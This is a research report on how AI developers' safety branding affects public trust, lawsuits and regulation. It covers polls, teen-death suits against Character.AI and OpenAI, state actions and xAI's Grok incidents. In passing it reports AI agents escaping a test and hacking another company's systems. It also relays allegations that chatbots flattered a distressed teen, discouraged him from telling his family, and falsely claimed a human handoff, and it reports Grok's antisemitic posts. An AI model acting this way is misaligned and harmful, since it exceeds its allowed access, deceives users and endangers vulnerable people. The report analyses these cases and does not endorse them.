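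Experiments can separate the effect of reputation from other differences between companies. *Ambivalence and irresponsibility* (Hang and Chen, 2024) combines an analysis of 1.1 million tweets with three laboratory experiments on about 1,500 people. When a company behaved irresponsibly, people felt more torn about it if it had a strong reputation for social responsibility. People who felt more torn judged the event as more severe, so the well-regarded company tended to lose more reputation than others. The tweets show how people react outside a laboratory but can't rule out other causes, so the causal evidence comes mostly from the experiments.

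This contradicts the insurance theory on average, though perhaps not for everyone. In a related paper, *Can corporate social reporting mitigate reputational risk?*, Chen, Hang and colleagues found that highly ambivalent people largely ignored a company's good record and focused on the event. People who felt little or no ambivalence took the record into account and blamed the company less. The same audience can therefore include both goodwill and disappointment, and the overall reaction depends on how many people fall into each group.

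### Claims about AI

The closest experiment on AI is about whether a company uses it at all. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 people in the United States to imagine buying cover from a fictitious health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Participants then read that they had fallen ill, that the insurer had paid less than they expected, and whether it had in fact used AI to calculate the payment. About 100 people saw each of the four versions and rated the company on seven-point scales.

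| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to company | Intention to renew | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it used no AI, and used none | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| Said it used no AI, but used it | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Said it used AI, but used none | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Said it used AI, and used it | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each false claim with the same claim when it was true. Falsely denying AI use lowered attitudes by 1.27 points, while falsely boasting about it lowered them by only 0.05, so they concluded that hiding AI use is worse than exaggerating it. Attitudes toward the two dishonest insurers differed by much less, 0.32 points. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the reported figures, is about 0.18, so the difference could be due to chance.

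Testing for a hypocrisy penalty also requires comparing the same conduct after different claims, which their comparison doesn't do. Among insurers that used AI, the one that had denied it scored 0.37 points lower on attitude than the one that had admitted it, and they scored almost the same on intention to renew. Among insurers that used no AI, the one that had falsely boasted of using it scored 0.95 points lower than the honest one. On this comparison, false boasting looks worse than false denial. Three of the four insurers received similarly poor ratings, and the only one that did better neither used AI nor claimed to. People may have been reacting to the mention of AI in a disappointing insurance decision as much as to the lie.

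*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) is a guide for managers that draws on De Freitas's research into how consumers react when AI products fail. He reports that people blame companies more if they overstated what their AI could do, citing Tesla's Autopilot driving system as one example. This finding appears to conflict with the small effect of boasting that Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found. One possible reason is that a driver who believes an exaggerated claim may rely on the system and get hurt, while an insurer's false boast about AI didn't cause the low payment. De Freitas also finds that people judge AI with humanlike features more harshly, which would matter for companion chatbots whatever their makers had said about safety.

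Neither work tests claims about safety. A company can truthfully describe what its AI does and still be careless with it, and a developer that promises caution may say little about its product's abilities. Experiments that vary a developer's safety claims are hard to find. Surveys address the subject but don't test the effect of such claims. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they trust the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, which measures a safety reputation.

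Researchers could adapt the design of the climate studies. They could show all participants the same chatbot incident, tell only half of them that the developer had presented itself as more careful than its competitors, and ask how much they blame the company. They would also need to vary the incident to see whether blame changes when the failure is in the same area as the developer's safety claims. Another group could read that the developer had admitted the weakness beforehand, which would test whether people forgive honest hypocrites when the hypocrite is a company and someone has been hurt.

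## How much the public knows about developers' safety claims

Safety claims can earn a developer goodwill or raise expectations only among people who have heard them. Pollsters rarely ask about these claims, but they do ask whether people have heard of a company and whether they trust it. People are unlikely to know what an unfamiliar company has promised, so the share who have heard of a company is a rough upper limit on the share who know its claims.

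### Name recognition

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology surveyed 2,187 registered voters through YouGov between March 13 and 20, 2026. Of these, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). At least 92% had heard of Google and Meta. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up, which is a sign that few respondents ticked names carelessly.

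Anthropic's figure may have been unusually high that month because its dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. Digiday reported that talk about the company became more positive after it refused the Pentagon's demand. People with a postgraduate degree were also 26 percentage points more likely to know Anthropic than people with a high school education or less, so officials and corporate buyers are probably much more familiar with it than the average voter. Democrats were 20 points more likely to know it than Republicans. Party also affects opinions. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did in the Axios Harris reputation ranking (Axios, 2026).

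Recognition of xAI was much higher in a poll that named its product. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 which AI tools they had heard of, and 51% chose Claude and 51% chose Grok, according to its self-published *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Anthropic's figure was about the same as in March, but xAI's had been only 15%. The Caltech list gave only the name "XAI", while Verasight's option read "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", which someone could tick after hearing of the chatbot, the company or its owner. One survey covered registered voters and the other all adults, but that can't explain much of xAI's 36-point gap, since Anthropic's two figures differ by four points.

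The consultancy Slingshot Strategies surveyed 1,087 adults from March 23 to April 3 and recorded their spoken answers to open questions. According to its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), most had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart, even though the question listed six companies, most of them with their chatbots. The few opinions mostly concerned ethics, surveillance and profit. Several people praised Anthropic for its stance on military and surveillance uses, and xAI and Palantir, a data analysis company, drew the most criticism. Views of xAI's chatbot, Grok, mostly followed views of Musk, so for many people xAI's reputation depends on him and not on what the company has published about safety.

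Low awareness is a bigger problem for the insurance theory than for the hypocrisy theory. A company has to earn goodwill before an incident, but a news story can tell readers about its safety claims and its failure at the same time. Slingshot's respondents reacted similarly to good news. Few had strong views on AI companies, but Anthropic's refusal drew praise across party lines once the interviewer described it. Still, people who learn of the claim and the failure together would probably react less strongly than people who had believed the claim for years.

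### Whom people trust

Morning Consult, a research company that sells brand-tracking data, asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results up to April 2026 as net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. For Google and Meta, the last two columns of the table refer to Gemini and Meta AI.

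| Developer | Heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues, March) | Heard of its AI product (Verasight, June) | No opinion on trust (Laughlin, March–April) | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 (Laughlin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47% | 51% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 90% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Google | 96% | 83% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Meta | at least 92% | 67% | 32% | −5.0 |
| xAI | 15% | 51% | 80% | −5.5 |
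| Character.AI | not asked | not asked | 64% | −2.5 |

Among the quarter of adults who had an opinion of Anthropic, about 65% trusted it, compared with 72% for Gemini and 58% for OpenAI. Anthropic's small gain over the year could easily be noise. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand, and if it surveyed 1,000 in each month, the standard error of Anthropic's change would be about 2 points. The falls at xAI and Meta AI are harder to dismiss as noise. Gemini gained the most, although Google's safety branding is less explicit than Anthropic's. Familiarity may explain Gemini's gain better than safety does. Laughlin notes that in Japan, where trust in Gemini has also risen quickly, Google Search is the most trusted brand.

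Anthropic had no visible advantage when voters were asked more directly. From May 2 to 4, the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. It worked with Veleonis, a consultancy that advises leaders on public opinion and so has a commercial interest in showing that companies have a trust problem. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59% chose none of the eight or were unsure. Google led with 10%, so at most 10% chose Anthropic. The same voters named a favourite more readily in other areas, with 54% choosing Google for online search.

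Distrust of AI companies' motives is another obstacle. Verasight asked why AI companies have proposed regulations. Of those surveyed, 9% said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw public interest and self-interest as equal motives, 43% said the proposals were designed to benefit the companies, and the rest were unsure. On these figures, about a quarter of adults see the partly unselfish motive that Godfrey's theory requires. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on May 6, only 13% agreed that AI companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might cause.

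Anthropic (2026), which has a stake in the answer, commissioned the largest survey. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. The result is unflattering for an AI company to publish, but it also supports Anthropic's call for mandatory independent testing. The published results treat AI companies as one group, so they don't show whether people trust Anthropic more than its rivals.

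Polls differ on how the public views Amodei compared with other AI leaders. In the co/efficient poll, voters viewed him unfavourably by a margin of 33 points, compared with 51 for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and 66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. But in an August poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab, about 75% distrusted Amodei to handle AI responsibly, against roughly 70% for Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Liking a chatbot apparently doesn't mean trusting the person who runs the company, since young adults are also more likely than older people to prefer Anthropic's Claude. In YouGov figures from Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation*, 10.6% of Gen Z adults who use AI preferred Claude, compared with 1.4% of baby boomers and older users.

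### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

To find out whether an incident changed people's minds, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after it. The obvious period to study is July to September 2026, when developers disclosed several incidents. In one, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.

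The best series for this purpose is a Reuters/Ipsos question first asked in March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that in a poll of 1,277 adults ending on September 20, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. If the August sample was about the same size, the standard error of that rise is around 2 points, so it may be chance. August is also a poor baseline because the July incident was already public. In September, people were reacting to other news too, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of AI and calls from major developers for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed. Because the question was about AI in general, even a clear change would not show which developer had lost trust.

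Other survey series end too early or are too infrequent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, so it could serve as a baseline if the centre asks the same questions again. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement in the Bentley-Gallup survey, but a yearly survey can't separate the summer from the months before it. Morning Consult's average net trust for ten AI brands had already fallen from a peak of about 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 by April 2026.

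Polls taken after the incidents show a sceptical public, but there are no matching earlier polls to compare them with. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In Britain, about three in five people told YouGov they had an unfavourable view of AI companies (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026).

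Morning Consult's daily tracking of each brand could fill this gap by showing whether net trust in Anthropic and OpenAI moved differently after July, but the effect might be hard to see. If an incident lowered net trust in Anthropic by ten points among the quarter of adults with an opinion of it, and everyone else still had no opinion, the national figure would fall by less than three points, which is close to the noise between two samples of 1,000. Company-level effects should be easier to find among people who already know the companies, such as customers and officials.

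### The airline argument

Safety branding might also do harm before anything goes wrong. Gioino (2026) argues in the *Fortune* article *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds people of danger and makes the whole industry look unsafe. She draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, since any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said the disaster finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

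Gioino's main AI example is Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions". It opens on a burning house. Later images include facial recognition software picking out faces in a crowd, someone asleep on the pavement and a graveyard, while a voice asks questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest rival, said of it, "i thought this was satire". Gioino thinks that engineers, corporate buyers and investors see Anthropic's warnings as diligence, but that a general audience remembers only the frightening pictures. Anthropic's first Super Bowl advertisement, however, focused solely on keeping Claude free of advertising, according to Search Engine Journal.

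If Gioino is right, comparing developers would miss the damage, because advertising that lowered trust in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally would leave the differences between them unchanged. The damage would show up only as a change in opinion of the whole industry, which many other things also affect.

Amodei had already rejected this explanation in an August post on X. He wrote that the public's negative view didn't come from executives' comments about risk, including his own, and that the industry had yet to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, as Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reported, and doubted that any public relations campaign could fix it. He has an obvious interest in this view, but other technologies offer some support for it. IPS Journal's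 commentary *Tech's own goal* attributes falling confidence in vaccines less to new scientific evidence than to declining trust in institutions. It says many sceptics believe that companies put profit before safety and that regulators serve the industry.

Polls give mixed evidence on whether warnings frighten people. In a May Morning Consult poll about AI companies, 39% of people agreed with a statement about the spread of misinformation and 38% with one about the threat to jobs, but only 20% agreed that AI products might end human civilization. That last figure would probably be higher if talk of catastrophe were driving distrust. But when Verasight asked directly about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down, 46% were very concerned and another 39% somewhat concerned. Either result could reflect news and films as much as anything developers have said. When Slingshot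 quoted Musk's warnings about AI, several people pointed out unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about, and they seemed to be accusing him of hypocrisy more than expressing fear.

Another survey is evidence against the airline argument. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports that safety guardrails ranked first among the things people said would increase their trust in AI, at 44%, ahead of more control for users at 41% and better accuracy at 40%. But people can want guardrails without wanting advertisements about them, just as passengers want well-maintained aircraft but would rather not see the maintenance.

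The Pan Am story also supports the hypocrisy theory at least as well as Gioino's. Pan Am had advertised its security, and the bombing was a security failure, so the failure matched the claim almost exactly. Airlines could also stop advertising safety without much harm because they still had to give a safety briefing on every flight. Chatbot users get no such briefing, so if a developer stopped talking about safety, users might assume that nobody was working on it.

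## Teen-harm lawsuits and the regulation of companion chatbots

Lawsuits record blame in more detail than polls do, because plaintiffs have to state what they think a company did wrong and can quote any statement they hold against it. Two suits over the deaths of teenagers allow a comparison between Character.AI, which sold entertainment, and OpenAI, whose founders promised to benefit humanity. The comparison is far from perfect, because OpenAI is much larger, people use its chatbot for many things besides companionship, and the suit against it came ten months later, after a judge had ruled on the first. But the Tech Justice Law Project represented both families, so legal style probably explains less of the difference between the suits than it otherwise might.

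### The two cases

| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | October 22, 2024, federal court in Florida | August 26, 2025, state court in San Francisco |
| Who died | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, in February 2024 | Adam Raine, aged 16, in April 2025 |
| Other defendants | The company's two founders and Google | Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors |
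| Consumer-law claim | Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | California's Unfair Competition Law |
| Position in December 2026 | Settled | Pending, alongside similar cases |

Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew her son into sexualised conversations, posed as a licensed therapist and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024) and the Tech Justice Law Project brought claims of negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, emotional distress and deceptive trade practices. They also claimed strict product liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it took care.

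In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including the one for deceptive practices, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Judges assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so she made no finding about what caused the death. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots. Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat their output as speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

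The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The anonymous legal site swspeech dates the settlement to January 7, 2026. By settling, Character.AI avoided a possible court finding against it.

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him harmful information about suicide and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. They say OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT readily refuses requests for copyrighted text. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, particularly its memory of past chats, humanlike expressions of empathy and tendency to flatter users. Their seven claims include defective design, failure to warn, wrongful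 death and unfair competition.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. It also calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that this description could decide the cases, because product liability law covers products and not services. The families were still waiting for an answer in December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described their cases in the San Francisco court.

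### How plaintiffs use safety statements

The Raines quote OpenAI's founding mission and its declaration that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and argue that the company betrayed both to win a race. They allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google event, that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that it treated its own safety framework as an afterthought. None of their seven claims is for breaking a promise, but they use the mission as evidence of motive, arguing that OpenAI understood the importance of caution and chose speed.

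The lawyers read that promise broadly, citing, for example, OpenAI's pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. Jan Leike, who helped to lead the team responsible, said after resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. But his team worked on the risk that AI could cause catastrophic harm to humanity, which has little direct connection with a distressed teenager. Lawyers apply a safety claim beyond the area in which the company made it, but whether jurors will do the same is unknown.

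The Raine family's lawyers are using OpenAI's technical disclosures as evidence of what the company knew. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The lawyers call this an admission that it had hidden a known flaw. The post doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the problem, though, and the lawyers accept that this may have been before the launch or in the months afterwards. The failure-to-warn claim is much stronger if OpenAI knew before April 2025.

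Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI also published a system card, a document describing a new model's tests. In it, GPT-4o had a perfect score on a self-harm test that used single questions but scored 73.5% on one that used longer conversations. The family argues that the earlier testing "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores". By replacing a poor test with a better one and publishing the results, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs evidence a more secretive company would have withheld.

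OpenAI's published rules for its models were also useful to the Raines. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse certain requests involving self-harm. In May 2024, it instructed the model to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation, and in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The Raines say OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. Their reading is contestable because the 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all discussion of it. The 2024 rules also required the model to encourage people to seek support and to offer crisis resources. OpenAI may have weakened a protection or changed its mind about what helps someone in distress, and we can't tell which from the rules alone.

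In other cases, plaintiffs say that a safety claim was false. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there, according to McGuireWoods (2025). If true, this would be a specific broken promise, and it would be just as deceptive from a company with no reputation for safety.

A fourth use treats safety work as creating a legal duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of "negligent undertaking", a doctrine under which someone who volunteers to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, for instance if those people relied on the protection. If courts accept the claim, a developer that builds a safeguard could face liability that a developer without one would avoid, although the developer without one could still face claims about defective design.

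### Whether OpenAI's statements hurt it more

Safety statements matter more in the suits against OpenAI than in those against Character.AI. The Raines devote a part of their complaint to the allegation that OpenAI abandoned its mission. The deception allegations against Character.AI centre more on the product. Garcia accused its characters of passing for real people, a therapist and even a lover, and Tech Justice Law called her case the first to seek to hold the company accountable for "willfully deceptive and predatory product design". But in her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also cited two 2023 interviews with Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders.

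Character.AI had weaker safety branding but was still accused of deception. Besides Garcia's claim, two Texas families sued it under their state's deceptive practices law in December 2024, and the Kentucky Attorney General accused it and its founders of "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts and practices". A misleading product or an ordinary reassurance to customers is enough to prompt such an accusation.

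A penalty for hypocrisy could explain the difference, but OpenAI also publishes far more than Character.AI, so its opponents have more to quote. Safety statements are also easy to add to a complaint whose main claims don't depend on them. The Raines, for example, could win on defective design even if OpenAI had promised nothing. Evidence of a penalty would have to come from a verdict or settlement that was larger because OpenAI broke its stated mission.

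The number of cases against OpenAI is no better as a measure, because a company with so many users could attract all these plaintiffs without any penalty for hypocrisy. When lawyers first asked a California court to coordinate eight of the cases in November 2025, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court coordinated twelve in February 2026, and Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in San Francisco that October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Two of the October plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

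Some suits concern violence against other people. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who had killed his mother and himself continue its case while a separate state case went ahead, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled on the overlap between the two cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI, which asked the court in November to dismiss their amended claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

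### Letters, orders and state lawsuits

Officials at first treated developers with very different reputations alike. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to AI companies about chatbots holding sexualised conversations with children. Their main evidence was internal Meta documents that allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", but they also sent the letter to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). That December, 42 attorneys general complained to Anthropic as well as Character.AI about flattering and delusional answers, citing at least six deaths (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*).

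Anthropic's safety reputation evidently didn't keep it off either list. That is weak evidence that such a reputation doesn't earn lenient treatment, because warning a whole industry takes officials little effort, and they would have to explain leaving out a large company.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was more selective. On September 11, 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots, protected children and made money from users' attention. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, and receiving one is not an accusation of breaking the law. OpenAI received one despite its founding mission. Anthropic did not, but it required Claude's users to be adults at the time, which explains the omission at least as well as its reputation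 does.

State lawsuits fell more heavily on OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on June 1, 2026, in what it called the first state-led case of its kind, alleging that they had released a harmful product "while falsely assuring users it was safe" (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Oregon followed in November.

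The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states' examples of this "façade of safety" include its nonprofit status, its pledge of computing power, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also cite its recent admissions about AI agents that broke into another company's systems, and Iowa brings a separate count over its testing of such agents. The states seek orders that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from making misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported.

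This is the most direct sign so far that safety branding can hurt a developer legally, but the evidence is weaker than the count of ten states suggests. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one decision than to eight. Many of their accusations also resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta, whose safety branding is much weaker. State officials usually sue companies like these under laws against unfair or deceptive conduct, so they have a reason to look for misleading assurances from any defendant. OpenAI's mission gave them more dramatic examples, but they could have cited an age rating against almost any popular app.

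The amount of money at stake depends more clearly on the number of users than on broken promises. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, a figure based on how many of its children use ChatGPT or have access to it. The state also seeks a penalty for each willful breach of its trade practices law, and OpenAI's statements could matter more to those penalties.

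### Companion-chatbot laws

Legislators have based their rules on what products do. California's SB 243, introduced in January 2025 after the Garcia suit and before the Raine suit, became law that October. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general chatbot can therefore count as a companion even if its maker never sold it as one. A developer's safety record, good or bad, does not change its duties under the law.

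Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York and Utah also passed chatbot laws in 2025.

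SB 243 also requires operators to publish their suicide-prevention procedure. This could narrow the difference in legal exposure between developers with and without safety branding, because plaintiffs can compare any operator's conduct with its published procedure.

Laws on the most advanced models deal with a different danger. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, but an opinion article in The New Republic (2026) argues that both states had catastrophes in mind. A developer could therefore have an excellent record under these laws and still do poorly under a companion-chatbot law. The same article notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that child safety risks "may be particularly acute". If a family sued Anthropic, the family's lawyers could use that warning as the Raines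 used OpenAI's blog post. The warning to investors also does not replace a warning to the people using the chatbot.

### Remedies and blame

Both companies responded publicly on the day they were sued. Character.AI announced new protections for minors when Garcia filed her case, eight months after her son's death, and OpenAI published its blog post four and a half months after Adam Raine's death. In November 2025, after more lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's order, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the product's main purpose. OpenAI instead kept its teenage users and added restrictions, including parental controls, a system for estimating users' ages and a ban on discussing suicide with minors. It relaxed other limits on mental health conversations a month after introducing them.

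So the entertainment company made the more drastic change. It may have had less choice, since it depended on the feature that families blamed, while ChatGPT had many other uses. The company also made its decision more than a year after the first suit, so the change is poor evidence of a sincere motive.

OpenAI's remedies have also become targets. It launched ChatGPT for Teens for users aged 13 to 18, and Oregon now describes the launch as a further push into the youth market. The state cites tests by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which the teen version offered no help in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. By naming a chatbot for teenagers, OpenAI made a more specific promise than it did in its founding mission, and one more directly related to the harm.

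According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI attributed Adam's death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, and said that he had broken its terms of service. The company expressed its "deepest sympathies" to the family in a separate blog post. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". Defendants generally have to raise every defence they may want to use, so the filing is not purely public relations, but the public can still read it.

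Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested this combination of sympathy and blame in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*. They showed 586 Americans a news story about a chatbot failure at a fictitious airline. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed its customers, with or without expressing empathy. Participants rated the airline's reputation on a seven-point scale.

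When its denial was empathetic, the airline scored about 4.3 whichever party the story had blamed. When it was not, the airline scored 3.96 if the story had blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed anyone else. The researchers conclude that blaming users with empathy can significantly reduce the damage. But every participant read a denial, so the experiment shows only that a sympathetic denial does better than a cold one, not how either compares with an apology or silence. In a smaller study of 58 people, the researchers found no consensus on who was responsible for the failure, and that uncertainty gives goodwill a chance to help.

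The results may not apply to the death of a child, where sympathy from the company the family blames could easily seem insincere. The fictitious airline also had no reputation for safety, so the experiment can't show whether blaming customers hurts a company more when it has promised to protect them.

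## xAI's Grok: incidents at a developer that does not sell itself on safety

If breaking a safety claim adds to the blame, a developer that never made one should escape that extra blame. xAI comes close to fitting that description, and its chatbot Grok was at the centre of two scandals within about six months. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and around the turn of 2026 people used it to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. The reactions give a rough idea of how much blame a developer can attract without hypocrisy, provided xAI really had made no safety claims.

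### What xAI and Musk had claimed

xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, have still made some public commitments and arguments about AI safety. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because he feared AI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He launched xAI four months later, arguing that a truth-seeking AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy. In May 2024 xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a safety framework. The February 2025 draft covered only unspecified future models. The final version came out that August, about three months after the company's own deadline.

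Few people would have known any of this, since only 15% of American voters recognised xAI's name in the March 2026 poll. The company's advertising promised the opposite. According to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses*, xAI marketed Grok from the outset as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

X, which has had the same owner as xAI throughout, had made more specific claims about protecting children. Musk said in November 2022 that removing child exploitation from the network was his first priority. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In one of its reports under that law, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle,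 2026). None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok.

So critics could not easily accuse xAI of hypocrisy over the antisemitic posts, though they had a stronger case over the images. They could not say in either case that xAI had presented itself as more careful than its rivals.

### The antisemitic posts and Grok 4

In early July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. On July 8 the Grok account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. On July 12 it apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed a code change outside the language model. It said the change had made Grok prone to echo X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. xAI removed the code and published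 Grok's new instructions. Musk had already attributed the behavior to Grok being too eager to please its users.

Officials did little. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, mainly because they insulted President Erdoğan and other national figures, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the posts, without a system card. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said that they at least tested for safety beforehand and documented the results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It published a short report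 on the model in August.

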